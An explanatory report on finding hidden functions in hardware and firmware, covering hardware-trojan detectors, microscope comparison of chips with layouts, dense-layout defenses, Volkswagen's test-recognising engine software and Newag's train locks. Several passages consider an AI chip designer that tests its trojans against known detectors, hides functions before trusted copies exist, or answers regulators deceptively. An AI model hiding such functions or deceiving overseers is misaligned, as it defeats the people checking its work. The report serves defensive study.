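FANCI had done very well on academic benchmarks, but the trojans in those benchmarks were not designed to evade it. *A Red Team/Blue Team Assessment of Functional Analysis Methods* (Waksman, Rajendran and colleagues, 2014) describes a harder test, the 2013 Embedded Systems Challenge, in which research groups from several continents tried to hide backdoors from FANCI, one in each design. They could start from any design, and some submitted no source code or no specification. The Columbia group had about three days to process the entries and spent roughly an hour per design reading what FANCI had flagged.

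FANCI caught every stealthy backdoor, including one triggered by a 66-bit code. It missed most of the backdoors that were often active, which it isn't meant to catch because their logic has ordinary control values. Conventional tests are much more likely to catch those, so Waksman and colleagues recommend using them alongside FANCI. One entry fell between the two categories, and FANCI did not easily detect it. Its list of gates looked obviously wrong, but it was hard to tell what the hidden function did.

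This is a good result for a prototype, though the conditions helped the defenders. They knew that every design contained exactly one backdoor, so they had a reason to keep reading until they found it. A reviewer at a chip company doesn't know whether there is anything to find. Waksman and colleagues don't count false alarms, and the closest measure of the work these caused is the hour spent reading each design. The designs were also small, with an original limit of 10,000 gates, less than a hundredth of the Leon3, although the organisers allowed some larger entries. Running time grew roughly in proportion to the length of the code, and a few designs would have needed more than the three days available on a single processor core. More computers would solve that problem, but reviewers would still need as much time to read each design.

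### Designers who know the tools

Later researchers built trojans that get past UCI and others that get past FANCI, as *Hardware Trojan Detection through Information Flow Security Verification* (2018) notes. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Hardware Trojans Detection* (2014), Haider, Jin and colleagues describe a decade in which new trojans repeatedly defeated existing countermeasures. They argue that a detector should find any trojan in a very large, precisely defined class, and that a low miss rate on a few published examples isn't enough.

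This affects how much an engineer can learn from a clean report. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an engineer thinks there is a 1% chance that a design contains a trojan. The tool catches 95% of trojans whose designers don't know about it, and the engineer correctly dismisses all false alarms. If the tool then finds nothing, the chance of a trojan drops to about 0.05%. But if the trojan's designer knows the tool and can get nine out of ten trojans past it, the chance only drops to about 0.9%, so the engineer has learned almost nothing from the scan. The designer's knowledge of the tool doesn't make a confirmed detection any less reliable.

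An AI that designs chips should probably be treated as a designer who knows how the detectors work. The algorithms for UCI and FANCI are published, and a model trained on technical literature may well have learned them. It could also run a detector on its own design before submitting it, if its tools allow that. The agent that revised its trojans until 83% of them passed did much the same, though it was instructed to. A human insider could do this too, but would need time and some expertise in detection.

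Defenders have some advantages. A trojan has to get past every check, and the contest showed that a backdoor active enough to escape FANCI is more exposed to ordinary tests. A company can also keep some of its tests and detectors away from its design systems, so that those systems can't test designs against them. It is hard to say how much this would help, because the published results mostly cover one detector at a time.

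Published scores are also less informative than they look. Researchers still test many new detectors on designs from Trust-Hub, a public collection of circuits with known trojans. Several infected designs can share the same original circuit, so a detector might do well partly because it was trained on the surrounding circuit. *Protocol effects on feature-based hardware-Trojan detection across Trust-Hub families* (2026) addresses the most obvious form of this problem by grouping designs by original circuit, but cannot rule out that different groups share blocks or were produced with the same scripts. HiPEAC, a European computing research network, says more generally that standard detection mechanisms can identify only known trojans.

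Some researchers have responded by looking for fewer kinds of trojan. Trippel and colleagues, including Matthew Hicks, who also worked on UCI, consider it computationally infeasible to check a design exhaustively for every possible trojan. Their tool, Bomberman, looks only for timers that set off an attack, and it defines them by their behavior rather than their wiring. This should make Bomberman harder to evade by rearranging the circuit, but a clean report doesn't rule out a trojan that waits for a network packet.

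Knowing how the detectors work helps an attacker much less when the inspector has a golden reference, a trusted version to compare against, because the inspector can look for any difference without a theory of what trojans look like. *A Golden-Free Formal Method for Trojan Detection in Non-Interfering Accelerators* (2023) notes that a suspect design often has no golden reference. However, a trusted design can serve as the reference for chips that a factory makes from it.

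## Four chips compared with their blueprints under a microscope

A customer with a trusted layout can check a factory's work by opening a finished chip and comparing it with the layout under a microscope. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested how well this works on four chips of different generations. Among 3,410,580 cells, 40 did not match the layout, or about one in 85,000, and the group found 37 of them.

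A standard cell is a ready-made block of a few transistors that performs one logic operation, such as outputting 1 only when both inputs are 1. Designers choose cells from a library for the foundry's process, and software arranges them in rows. Filler cells, which perform no logic, occupy the gaps. A dishonest foundry could put a logic cell where the layout has a filler cell, or replace one logic cell with another of the same size.

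The group could not add cells to finished chips, so they altered the design files. Thorben Moos had designed all four chips during his doctoral research at Ruhr University Bochum and had a foundry make them. He then changed his design files, and his colleagues searched for the differences without knowing what or where they were, according to the university's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips*. Each file differed from its chip in ten random places. In four of them, the file showed filler where the chip had a logic cell, as if the foundry had added the cell. In the other six, it showed the wrong logic cell. These changes did not form a working trojan, but a trojan inserted by a foundry would leave the same kind of differences.

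### How the comparison works

A chip's transistors lie beneath several layers of metal wiring, so the group photographed the chips from the back. They milled and etched away the silicon underneath the cells, which destroys the chip, and scanned what remained with an electron microscope. The picture of one chip combines 4,225 images.

Software then had to align the picture with the layout precisely enough to identify every cell. The picture was a mirror image because it showed the back of the chip. Small errors in joining the images had also distorted it into a slight trapezoid, so the software had to correct the perspective as well as the size and rotation. It could then cut out the image of each cell and label it with the cell type given in the layout.

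To find added cells, the program looks for vias wherever the layout has filler. Vias are small vertical connections that link a logic cell to the wiring above it, and they appear as bright dots in the image. Filler cells have none. The program reduces the noise in the image, keeps the pixels above a certain brightness, and flags the cell if it finds any spots of the right size and contrast.

A replaced cell is harder to find because both the right cell and the wrong one have vias. The program takes one cell of each type from the picture as a template and compares all the others with the same label against it. If necessary, it makes a second comparison based on the positions of the vias. The reference pictures come from the chip itself, so the customer doesn't need another chip known to be clean. If the template were itself a replaced cell, nearly every other cell with that label would fail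 to match, and the mistake would be obvious.

### Results for the four chips

The size in nanometres in the table is that of the smallest structure a factory can reliably produce on the chip.

| Chip | Cells | Area | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 2.09 mm² | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 1.85 mm² | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours |
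| 40 nm | 917,819 | 1.05 mm² | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 0.96 mm² | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours |

The comparison took another two to five hours of computing per chip. All three misses were replaced cells on the 28 nm chip, which also produced most of the false alarms.

There were 517 false alarms in total, about 13 for every real change. At a minute each, one person could check them all in under nine hours. The false positive rate was about 0.015%, roughly 80 times lower than that of UCI, the tool that looks for unused logic in a design. The two tools count different things, so the comparison is loose, but it gives an idea of how much a trusted reference helps. Dust and debris caused 161 of the false alarms. On the 28 nm chip, a single speck or hair can cover a whole row of cells. The Bochum group expects better results from working in a clean room with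 a microscope built for photographing chips.

Six replaced cells are too few to measure the detection rate at 28 nm, since finding three of them is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 88%. Even a rate of 50% would be useful against a larger trojan, because an inspector only has to find one suspicious cell to start an investigation. If each of ten replaced cells had an independent 50% chance of escaping notice, all ten would escape only about once in a thousand inspections. But Moos chose the cells at random, and an attacker would choose the ones that are hardest to tell apart.

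### Cells that look alike

The misses could have come from noisy images or from cells that really look the same. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, re-examined the images to find out which. The original group had published the images, along with simplified versions of the altered layouts, as *Back-Side SEM Images and Respective Modified GDSII Chip Designs*.

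Dorschel and colleagues reduce each cell to the positions of its vias. For every cell type, they take 50 examples from the picture, line them up, and keep only the vias that appear in most of them. This removes nearly all the noise, because a speck of dust rarely falls on the same spot in many cells. They can then compare any two types with a similarity score:

similarity = vias that match ÷ all distinct vias in the two cells

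Two vias match if they lie within half the chip's minimum spacing of each other. In one example, two cells share 12 vias and another four have no match, so the score is 12/16, or 0.75. A score of 1 means the two patterns are identical.

This search for replaced cells flags a cell only if another type fits it clearly better than the type named in the layout. The 2023 method flagged any cell that fitted the type named in the layout badly. The difference matters for dirty or blurred cells, which fit every type badly, so no other type is clearly better.

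This method found all 24 replaced cells, including the three that the original group had missed. The number of false alarms for replaced cells fell from 136 to 30 on the 90 nm chip and from 343 to 91 on the 28 nm chip, but rose slightly on the 40 nm chip, from 11 to 16. On the 65 nm chip it rose from 6 to more than 5,000, because the program classified bright flaws in the images as vias. Dorschel and colleagues suggest using the two methods together, since they tend to fail on different images. The new result is a little less convincing than the old one as a test of detection, because Moos, who chose the original changes, is a co-author, and the team already knew that the older method had missed three cells.

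The more important finding is that every cell library contained a few pairs of cells that have different functions but look almost or exactly the same. Dorschel and colleagues scored the similarity of every pair of cells with the same width but different functions. The average score was between 0.35 and 0.37 for the three older chips and 0.50 for the 28 nm chip, so most cells are easy to tell apart. However, five pairs in the 28 nm library had identical via patterns, as did one pair each in the 90 nm and 40 nm libraries. The closest pair in the 65 nm library scored 0.97. In most of the look-alike pairs, one cell's output is the opposite of the other's. In a design exercise that didn't involve making any chips, Dorschel and colleagues confirmed that an attacker could do serious damage with such cells.

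Better equipment would have helped with some of the difficulty at 28 nm, but not all of it, because sharper pictures of the same kind cannot separate two identical patterns. Dorschel and colleagues expect the problem to get worse in newer generations, where cells are smaller and more regular. That is plausible, though they examined only one 28 nm library and nothing newer.

Designers can avoid most of the problem in new chips, though not in existing ones, by telling their design software not to use the look-alike cells. There are usually several ways to build the same function out of other cells. Dorschel and colleagues barred the nine cell types that make up the five identical pairs from a 28 nm processor design. The area grew by 0.013%, power use grew by 0.022%, and the effect on timing was 0.047%. A foundry could still put a barred cell into the chip, but the comparison would catch it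 because it would no longer resemble the cell that belongs there. Somebody has to check each library for look-alikes once, which took two to four hours of manual work and up to about a day of computing on a laptop.

### Changes that leave the drawing intact

All of these comparisons rely on shapes, but a foundry can also change a transistor's doping, the traces of other elements that determine how each region of silicon conducts electricity, without changing any shape. Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues (2014), in *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans*, altered two designs in this way without adding a transistor or wire. One was a random-number generator based on an Intel design. Its output became much easier to guess, but it still passed its built-in self-test and a standard set of statistical tests. Becker and colleagues believed that ordinary microscope inspection would miss such changes,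 and that a special set-up that could see them would be impractical for a chip with millions of transistors.

They were too pessimistic about what a microscope can show. Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues (2014), in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits*, examined a test chip based on the same principle and could distinguish all four combinations of doping in electron microscope images. The practical objection is still partly valid, because the inspector has to photograph the layer where the wiring meets the transistors, which can take up to 16 times as many images as a layer of metal wiring. Dorschel and colleagues left this kind of imaging out of their study because they expect it to be expensive and difficult across a whole chip.

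Yang, Hicks and colleagues (2016, *A2*) built A2, the demonstration trojan that needs only two extra cells, to escape a different kind of check, the tests that companies run on finished chips. Its analog trigger is a capacitor that gradually collects charge and starts the attack when it is full. A digital simulation cannot represent the slowly rising charge because it treats every wire as either 0 or 1. But the extra cells take up space, and Puschner and colleagues found all 16 cells added in their experiment. Their search might well find A2 too, although they did not try it.

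### From one square millimetre to 800

The chips in the 2023 study had areas of about one to two square millimetres, while the largest AI chips measure around 800. The time needed to inspect one of those is a rough extrapolation, not a published result. The 28 nm chip took 36 hours for 0.962 mm², or about 37.4 hours per square millimetre. At that rate, a single microscope would need

800 mm² × 37.4 hours per mm² ≈ 29,900 hours ≈ 3.4 years,

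running day and night. The number of false alarms would grow as well. The original method would produce about 300,000, and one person who spent a minute on each would need 5,000 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work. With the newer method for replaced cells, there would be about 90,000.

The imaging time could easily be several times longer or shorter. It would be about 14 months at the 65 nm chip's rate and about 4.6 years at the 40 nm chip's rate, so the microscope's settings evidently matter as much as the generation of the chip. The University of Florida's *Trojan Scanner* (2021), a set of lecture slides, lists imaging times for a 130 nm chip of 2.25 mm² that range from minutes to almost 31 days, depending on the magnification, the resolution and how long the beam rests on each point. At the slowest settings, 800 mm² would take about 30 years. The newest AI chips also have much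 finer structures than a 28 nm chip. If seeing them required pixels half as wide, there would be four times as many pixels, and the imaging time would increase from 3.4 years to almost 14.

Forty microscopes could finish the 3.4 years of work in about a month. A government or a large chip buyer could probably afford that for an important design. An inspector could also save time by photographing only the most sensitive parts, such as the circuits that store keys or control access to memory, but would miss a trojan anywhere else.

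A complete inspection covers only one chip and destroys it. If the foundry altered every chip in the batch, inspecting one is enough. If it altered 10% of them, an inspector who examined ten random chips would have a 35% chance of seeing only clean ones, and would have to examine 29 to bring that chance below 5%. Imaging 29 chips like the 28 nm one would take about six weeks on one microscope, and imaging 29 chips of 800 mm² would take almost a century. Methods that leave the chip intact would remove this problem, but according to Dorschel and colleagues, X-ray imaging at a high enough resolution currently requires a particle accelerator, and infrared imaging can't show enough detail.

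### A contest over empty space

Because inspection is so slow, it would be better to make a chip that a foundry cannot alter. A trojan that adds circuitry needs room for its cells and free paths for its wires, so a tightly packed layout should be harder to change. In *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*, Knechtel, Eslami and colleagues (2025) tested this in a contest between 23 chip designers and three attackers, using layouts for a 7 nm process.

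Four teams of designers spent an estimated 3,240 hours on six cryptographic circuits. They shrank the layouts, filled gaps with extra working cells, and shifted other cells so that few large gaps remained. The rules prohibited ordinary filler because an attacker can simply remove it. The densest layout used almost 95% of the available positions. A much higher density is impractical because the wires become too crowded.

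The attackers spent about 1,080 hours, a third as many as the defenders. They prepared 36 trojans, each of which increased the number of cells by less than 0.5%, and automated their insertion. At their most aggressive setting, they fitted every trojan into every protected layout, but most of the layouts then broke rules on timing or manufacturing, and a factory might have been unable to make them. The attackers tried repairing some of these errors by hand. Based on those trials, Knechtel and colleagues estimate that about 45% of the insertions would have been fully workable with the methods from the contest. The attackers kept improving their methods for several months afterward, and the figure rose to 84% for the layouts of the three best teams.

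The 84% is somewhat unfair to the defenders, who had stopped improving their layouts by then. But a real foundry also receives the layout only after the designer has finished. The organisers told the attackers which parts of each circuit held sensitive data and how fast the circuit had to run, which a real attacker might not know. The 7 nm process was an academic model of a modern factory's process, and nobody made any chips.

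Dense packing makes an attack harder work but doesn't prevent it, so a customer who distrusts the foundry still has to inspect the finished chip. Nobody tested in the contest whether a microscope would have found the 36 trojans. Knechtel and colleagues note that this kind of inspection gets harder with each new chip generation, and the 7 nm process is well beyond the most advanced one in the Bochum experiment.

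### An honest blueprint

The contest and both imaging studies assume that the designer's layout contains nothing malicious. Puschner and colleagues say so at the start of their summary. Dorschel and colleagues exclude dishonest employees of the design company, compromised design software and malicious blocks from suppliers.

The Bochum experiment also shows why the assumption is necessary. Moos changed the layouts and left the chips alone, and the program still flagged the mismatches. It can detect that a chip and a layout differ, but not which of them somebody has tampered with. This could be useful if someone altered the file late and the company had kept an earlier copy it trusted, because the chip would differ from that copy. But an AI that hides a function while it writes the RTL or places the cells does so before any such copy exists, so the chip would match every version of the layout.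 The company would then have to examine the design itself to find the function, or use the chip in a way that doesn't require trusting it.

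## Volkswagen's engine software that recognised the emissions test

A product can match its blueprint and still contain a function that its manufacturer hides. Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-documented large case. Their engine software kept pollution low during official tests and let it rise on the road. The company sold almost 590,000 of these cars in the United States, starting with model year 2009, and put such software in about 11 million cars worldwide before regulators made the matter public in September 2015. On the road, the cars sold in the United States emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that damage the lungs, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*.

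American regulators call such a function a defeat device. The legal definition covers anything that makes emission controls less effective in conditions drivers can reasonably expect, with exceptions such as starting the engine or protecting the car from damage.

### How the software recognised a test

In an official test, a driver follows a prescribed pattern of speeds while the car stays in place on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets its wheels turn. The main American pattern, FTP-75, takes about 31 minutes and covers 17.8 kilometres at an average of 34 km/h. Regulators publish these patterns so that any laboratory can repeat the test, but this also lets a carmaker write software to look for them.

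*How They Did It* (Contag, Li and colleagues, 2017) explains how Volkswagen's version worked. The engine control unit, a small computer made by Bosch, reads the car's sensors and controls the fuel injectors and air valves. Bosch wrote its software, and Volkswagen adjusted it for each model by setting constants. When the engine started, the software went into test mode if the temperatures and air pressure were within certain limits, which were wide enough to include most ordinary trips. It then looked for evidence that the car was not being tested.

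From 2007 the software used time and distance, among other evidence, to recognise emissions tests. For each test pattern, it stored two curves giving the shortest and longest distance that a car following the test could have covered at each moment. If the actual distance fell outside those limits, the software ruled out that test for the rest of the trip. Once it had ruled out every test, it switched to road mode. A car on a motorway at 120 km/h would cover the whole distance of the FTP-75 test in nine minutes, so it would soon fall outside that test's limits. The software checked five patterns at first, then seven, and later ten. For three of the ten it also used the angle of the steering wheel, because a driver doesn't need to steer on a dynamometer. Holding the wheel more than 20 degrees from straight for over a second ruled those three out.

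Switching to road mode during a test would have made the car fail, a much more serious mistake than staying in test mode on the road, which only made the car run cleaner than it had to. General Motors had used a cruder version of the same idea in Cadillacs from 1991 to 1995. Testers kept the air conditioning off, so the software took running air conditioning as a sign that the car was not being tested. Firmware can also detect situations other than tests, as in Polish trains that recognised a rival's workshop.

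### What changed on the road

Feeding some of a diesel engine's exhaust back into the engine reduces NOx but produces more soot, which clogs the particulate filter. According to a complaint by New York's attorney general that Contag and colleagues cite, Volkswagen's filter would have lasted only 50,000 miles in normal use, but the rules required 120,000. The software could therefore change how much exhaust the engine took back in, and it changed the fuel injection too. Larger engines developed by Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, cleaned the exhaust with a urea solution and used less of it on the road than during the test. This let Audi fit a smaller tank, which left more room for luggage.

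In 2012, parts began to fail in American customers' cars. Volkswagen's engineers suspected that the cars were not always recognising normal driving and were spending too long in test mode, which strained the exhaust system. They explained this to two supervisors, who told them to destroy the document they had used, according to facts Volkswagen admitted in its plea agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice. The engineers then made the cars start in road mode and switch to test mode only when they recognised a test, and they activated the steering check. Volkswagen installed the new version in existing cars during maintenance and told regulators and customers that it was an improvement.

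### Three cars on Californian roads

Researchers found the discrepancy while testing diesel cars for the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation that wanted to show European lawmakers that such cars could meet strict American limits. They were not looking for cheating. The ICCT called for proposals in November 2012 and the tests took place in spring 2013, according to a project timeline from West Virginia University's centre for engine and emissions research (CAFEE, 2019).

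*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) describes the centre's road tests of three diesel cars. The group checked the cars for faults, fitted them with portable exhaust analysers, and drove them on five routes covering cities, motorways and mountains. They also drove one car almost 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State. California's regulator tested two of the cars on a dynamometer.

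| Car | NOx on the five road routes | NOx in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| A | 15 to 35 times the limit | 0.022 g/km, about half the limit |
| B | 5 to 20 times the limit | 0.016 g/km, just over a third of the limit |
| C | At or below the limit, except about 10 times in the mountains | Not tested |

Car A emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much NOx on the road as in the laboratory. A cold start couldn't explain this, since the road tests began with a warm engine, which should produce less NOx. Car C met the limit on most routes, which makes a fault in the instruments less likely. Car B averaged six times the limit on the long trip but stayed below it on flat stretches at a steady speed, so a researcher who had measured only those stretches would have missed the excess emissions.

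Thompson and colleagues did not name the manufacturers or claim to know the cause. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later connected the two high results to Volkswagen.

Road tests can show that a car emits more than it did in the laboratory, but they do not show why, so the gap alone does not prove that the car has an illegal defeat device. After the scandal, the British, German and French governments tested almost 150 diesel models on the road, and about 90% exceeded the limit they had met in the laboratory, according to an article from the University of Michigan. Those carmakers generally did not hide the cause but claimed that legal exemptions applied. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Bilprodusenter vant første runde i stor diesel-rettssak* reports that in July 2026 the High Court in London rejected most of the main accusations against five carmakers,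 after a trial over 20 sample vehicles. The owners' lawyers want to appeal, according to Leigh Day's *Lawyers to appeal Dieselgate trial judgment* (2026).

### Sixteen months of questions

The California Air Resources Board, working with the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), ran more tests and asked Volkswagen increasingly detailed questions from May 2014, when the university delivered its final report, to September 2015. Volkswagen's staff blamed driving patterns and technical problems, and offered repairs that left the real cause in place.

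The regulators then threatened not to certify the 2016 models, which would have prevented Volkswagen from selling them. Supervisors approved a script that would have kept the software secret at a meeting on 19 August 2015. One employee ignored the script and told the regulators that some cars treated their exhaust differently on the dynamometer than on the road. The company formally admitted to using a defeat device on 3 September.

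Even then, the regulators had heard only about the smaller engines. They had asked Audi in January 2015 whether its larger engines had the same problem. Audi's staff said in March that the larger engines did not, and California approved the 2016 models the next day. Audi did not admit that these engines had a defeat device until November, after the EPA had accused it of using one, and it admitted to further elements in 2016. Finding one hidden function in a manufacturer's products evidently did not reveal the others.

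### Searching 963 copies of the firmware

Contag and colleagues studied the code without help from Volkswagen or Bosch. They got some of it from car tuners, who modify engine software to improve performance, and the rest from Volkswagen's online portal for repair shops. Tuners had also been trading Bosch's function sheets, which use diagrams to show what each part of the software does. One 8,771-page function sheet describes the logic for recognising a test on page 3,102, where it is called an "acoustic condition". The documents had not come directly from Bosch, so the group checked that important parts matched the firmware.

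One member of the group, Felix Domke, had already helped work out how the function operated in one Volkswagen model. The group wrote a program called CurveDiff to look for it in many others. CurveDiff reads the firmware without running it, because the code is hard to run outside its own controller.

CurveDiff first converts the machine code into a form in which it can trace where each value comes from and where it goes. It then finds every place where the firmware looks up a point on a stored curve, a common operation in engine software. Next it searches for pairs of lookups that use the same input but different curves, and whose results serve as the lower and upper limits on one quantity. In Volkswagen's function, the input is time and the quantity is distance. Finally, it compares the two curves with published emissions tests. It adds up a test's speeds to get the distance d(t) covered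 by each time t, and reports a match if

lower(t) ≤ d(t) ≤ upper(t)

throughout the first 90% of the test. It ignores the last 10% because some versions switched to road mode just before the end, when the test would hardly register the change.

The group ran CurveDiff on 963 firmware images, which are complete copies of a controller's software. The tool finished analysing 924, typically in under two minutes each, and found a potential defeat device in 406 of these, or 44%. At least one pair of curves was active in 333 of the 406. In the other 73, Volkswagen had set the curves so that no trip could match them. CurveDiff also confirmed that the result of the check changed the exhaust recirculation settings in 247 images. Some images that could still recognise a European test dated from as late as October 2016, a year after the scandal broke. This alone doesn't show that those cars still polluted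 more on the road.

The 44% is a share of firmware versions, not cars, and one model can have many versions. It is also weak evidence of how well such a program would find an unfamiliar function, because the group knew what to look for. They found a different device in the Fiat 500X by hand. The car's software began to clean out the NOx trap in the exhaust less often about 27 minutes after the engine started, which is roughly the length of a standard test. That requires only a timer, so CurveDiff, which looks for pairs of curves, would miss it.

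In *Catching Defeat Devices*, Bernard, German and colleagues (2019) propose a seven-step method that uses vehicle tests to look for suspicious changes in emission controls, without examining the code. This is slower than scanning a file, but it doesn't require knowing how the programmer wrote the function.

### If an AI had written the function

The West Virginia researchers could measure Volkswagen's cheating because it affected most ordinary driving. In hardware trojan terms, the trigger was any trip that did not resemble a test, and the payload was extra pollution. If the trigger had been rare, as in a dormant trojan, a researcher could have driven the car for years without seeing a difference. Measuring a device in normal use would still help detect a hidden function that is active then, especially if the instruments, like those used in California, do not rely on the device's own software.

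A malfunction can also expose a hidden function, as nearly happened with Volkswagen's in 2012. Recognising a test reliably from a car's movements is difficult. Engineers from Volkswagen and IAV, an engineering firm that helped to write the function, had driven test cars in the United States to see whether it worked, according to IAV's plea agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice. An AI that wrote something similar might have no way to try it on a real car, and its mistakes could be easier to notice. Malfunctions are less likely to expose a function triggered by something like a single secret number, because the software either receives that number or does not.

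Regulators got an answer from Volkswagen because people there knew it and the company wanted to sell its next models. If an AI had added the function on its own, legal pressure would be less effective, because the company could honestly deny knowing about it. A regulator could still withhold approval until the company had searched its code, and could demand the records of what the AI had written and why. It could also question the model, but a misaligned model might give deceptive answers, as Volkswagen's staff did.

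Engineers objected to the function in autumn 2006, and in November a supervisor told them to continue and not to get caught. Six Volkswagen supervisors, engineers at Volkswagen and Audi, and a manager and several engineers at IAV eventually knew about it. It still stayed secret for almost nine years, and an insider first gave American regulators a clear hint more than a year after the road measurements. The case might therefore seem to show that human insiders are a poor safeguard, and that little would be lost if nobody knew about a hidden function.

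That is mostly right about the initial discovery, which depended on outsiders with a measuring device, but less convincing about what followed. The regulators had good evidence of a discrepancy for over a year but lacked the explanation until an employee gave it to them. Insiders also left emails and presentations that prosecutors could use, although staff destroyed some of the files. Contag and colleagues showed that outsiders can find the function in the code, but they did so after the admission, when they knew there was something to find. Without an insider, the regulators might have had to search the firmware for an explanation themselves. AI models can now do some of that work, but a dormant function would have produced no excess pollution to prompt a search.

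## Polish trains that stopped running after independent repair

In 2022, engineers began searching through unfamiliar firmware in Poland because several trains would not start. The trains belonged to Lower Silesian Railways, a regional operator with eleven Impuls 45WE electric trains built by the Polish manufacturer Newag. They were due for a mandatory overhaul after a million kilometres. An independent workshop, Serwis Pojazdów Szynowych (SPS), had won the contract for all eleven with a bid of about $5.5 million. Newag had bid about $750,000 more, according to BadCyber's *Dieselgate, but for trains* (2023), a detailed account of the technical work.

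SPS took the first train apart, had the components checked and put it back together, following a manual of about 20,000 pages. The on-board computer showed the train as ready to run, but the inverters, which power the motors, supplied no voltage. The second train failed in the same way. When SPS coupled a working train to one of the dead ones to tow it, the working train stopped too, and the mechanics could not explain why. Another Impuls broke down after servicing at a different workshop, in Szczecin. With its six longest trains out of service, the operator had to cut its timetable. Newag said a "safety system" had blocked the trains, but the manual did not mention such a system.

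### Comparing dead trains with working ones

SPS faced penalties of over $1,000 per day of downtime. Someone there searched the web for Polish hackers and found Dragon Sector, a team that had done well in hacking contests. Two of its members, Michał Kowalczyk and Sergiusz Bazański, took the job with Jakub Stępniewicz, who had experience in industrial automation.

The team had no source code or documentation for the on-board computer. The computer maker's tools could load new software onto it but could not copy out the existing software. One of the team's two spare computers stopped responding after they loaded an older version. They eventually found a debugging interface and used it to copy out the memory byte by byte. They also had to improve Ghidra, a program that translates machine code into a more readable form, because no good tools existed for this type of processor.

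The team then compared the memory of computers from trains that ran with that of computers from trains that should have run but didn't. This was slow because almost every train had a different software version and set of functions, so most of the differences were irrelevant. But a few stored values were set in one train and zero in another. The team could test their guesses at a desk, because a computer taken out of its train works briefly before it detects that the rest of the train is missing. That was long enough to see whether it would let the inverters run.

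Nobody knew whether any of these trains was clean, so none was a golden reference. A train that ran was still an adequate reference for finding out what was stopping the others. The team found a record in the computer's settings that a lock had been activated, but had yet to explain the code that activated it.

By then Lower Silesian Railways was about to cancel SPS's contract. The team found a promising combination of settings less than a day before the operator's representatives were due to visit, and the first train started 48 minutes before they arrived. INCIBE's *Polish hackers repair trains deliberately blocked by manufacturer* reports that it took two months to get the trains running.

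### What the code contained

It took the team several more months, and hundreds of hours of reading code, to work out why the trains had stopped. They eventually examined 29 trains from several operators and found that 24 had functions the official instructions didn't mention. The table lists the conditions they reported, though possibly no single train had them all.

| Trigger | Effect |
|---|---|
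| At least 10 days in one of several workshop areas | The train would not run |
| More than 21 days without moving | The train would not run |
| A replaced part with a different serial number | The train would not run |
| A million kilometres travelled | The train reported a breakdown |
| Certain dates from November 2021 onwards | The train reported a compressor fault and would not raise its pantographs, the arms that collect current from the overhead line |

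The team recognised two numbers in the workshop lock's code as coordinates near the main railway station in Bydgoszcz, next to a site of Pesa, a rival manufacturer that also maintains trains. The code defined seven rectangles on the map, most of them around workshops that could compete with Newag for repairs. One was around Newag's own workshop, but there the lock also required an extra setting, presumably so that someone could test the lock.

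The date lock contained a mistake. BadCyber describes a rule that reported a compressor fault if the day was at least 21, the month at least 11 and the year at least 2021. The train was due for servicing in November 2021, so the rule's author probably meant it to fail from 21 November onwards. But the rule checks the day and month separately, so it is true only from 21 to 30 November and 21 to 31 December each year. The train went in for maintenance early and was out of service until January 2022, when the condition was false again. It failed on 21 November 2022, when it wasn't in a workshop, and the mechanics could find nothing wrong with its compressor. The condition holds on only 21 days a year, so a test run on a random day would have had about a 6% chance of triggering it.

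The team also found that pressing a certain sequence of buttons in the cab and on the computer's screen unlocked a train. After the media reported that SPS had got a train running, a software update removed this option. One train contained a device labelled as a converter and connected to a mobile-phone modem. The on-board computer sent it information about the lock, and the rest of the train kept working when the team removed it. The device may have let someone monitor the train remotely, but BadCyber reports no case of anyone using it to stop a train.

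In *Newag admits* (2024), an article critical of the manufacturer, rysiek explains that the team changed only the settings, which the computer stores separately from its program. Changing the program would have meant certifying the new version before the trains could legally return to public tracks. The locking code therefore presumably stayed in the trains after they were running again. The team did not repair the train with the date lock, because that lock had no setting to clear.

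### Newag's denial

Newag's *Czy polska kolej jest bezpieczna?* ("Are Polish railways safe?", 2025) denies that the company ever added anything intended to make trains fail or to keep competitors from servicing them. It blames SPS for taking on work it was not equipped to do. It argues that the maintenance manual is only one of six kinds of documentation that Polish rules require, and that an overhaul at this level also requires access to the control software. Neither SPS nor the operator had a licence for that software or tried to buy one. When SPS wrote to Newag in April 2022, it asked only for a price for starting a train. Newag wanted the train sent to its plant in Nowy Sącz, but SPS replied that it could not send it because it had asked a court to have an expert inspect the trains.

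Newag also accuses SPS of tampering. It examined data from one train's black-box recorder and told prosecutors in June 2022 that someone had interfered with it. SPS had already denied altering the software. Newag says unauthorised changes to a control system can cause various anomalies and endanger passengers, and that any affected train should stay out of service until a licensed company has checked it. It also says SPS had previously fitted wheels and brake discs that did not match the trains' documentation. Newag further accuses the hackers of teaching others how to attack trains by describing their methods in public, and says this extends to other manufacturers' trains with the same controllers.

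Radio Kraków's *Afera wokół firmy Newag nie cichnie* reports the experts' allegation that the motive of Newag, the manufacturer, was to force repairs and take over service contracts. Newag answers that maintenance is only about 5% of its business and that breakdowns damage the reputation for reliability that helps it sell new trains. The point about reputation is reasonable, but the one about maintenance is weaker, since 5% of the company's 2020 revenue of about 1.33 billion złoty would be some 66 million złoty.

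Newag's own statements are a bigger problem for the tampering theory. Its chronology records that the operator reported faults on two more trains in June 2022, and that these faults had appeared before the trains went for overhaul. More importantly, as rysiek points out, Newag later said in its lawsuit that nobody installed modified software as part of Dragon Sector's work. If so, the team can't have added the locks.

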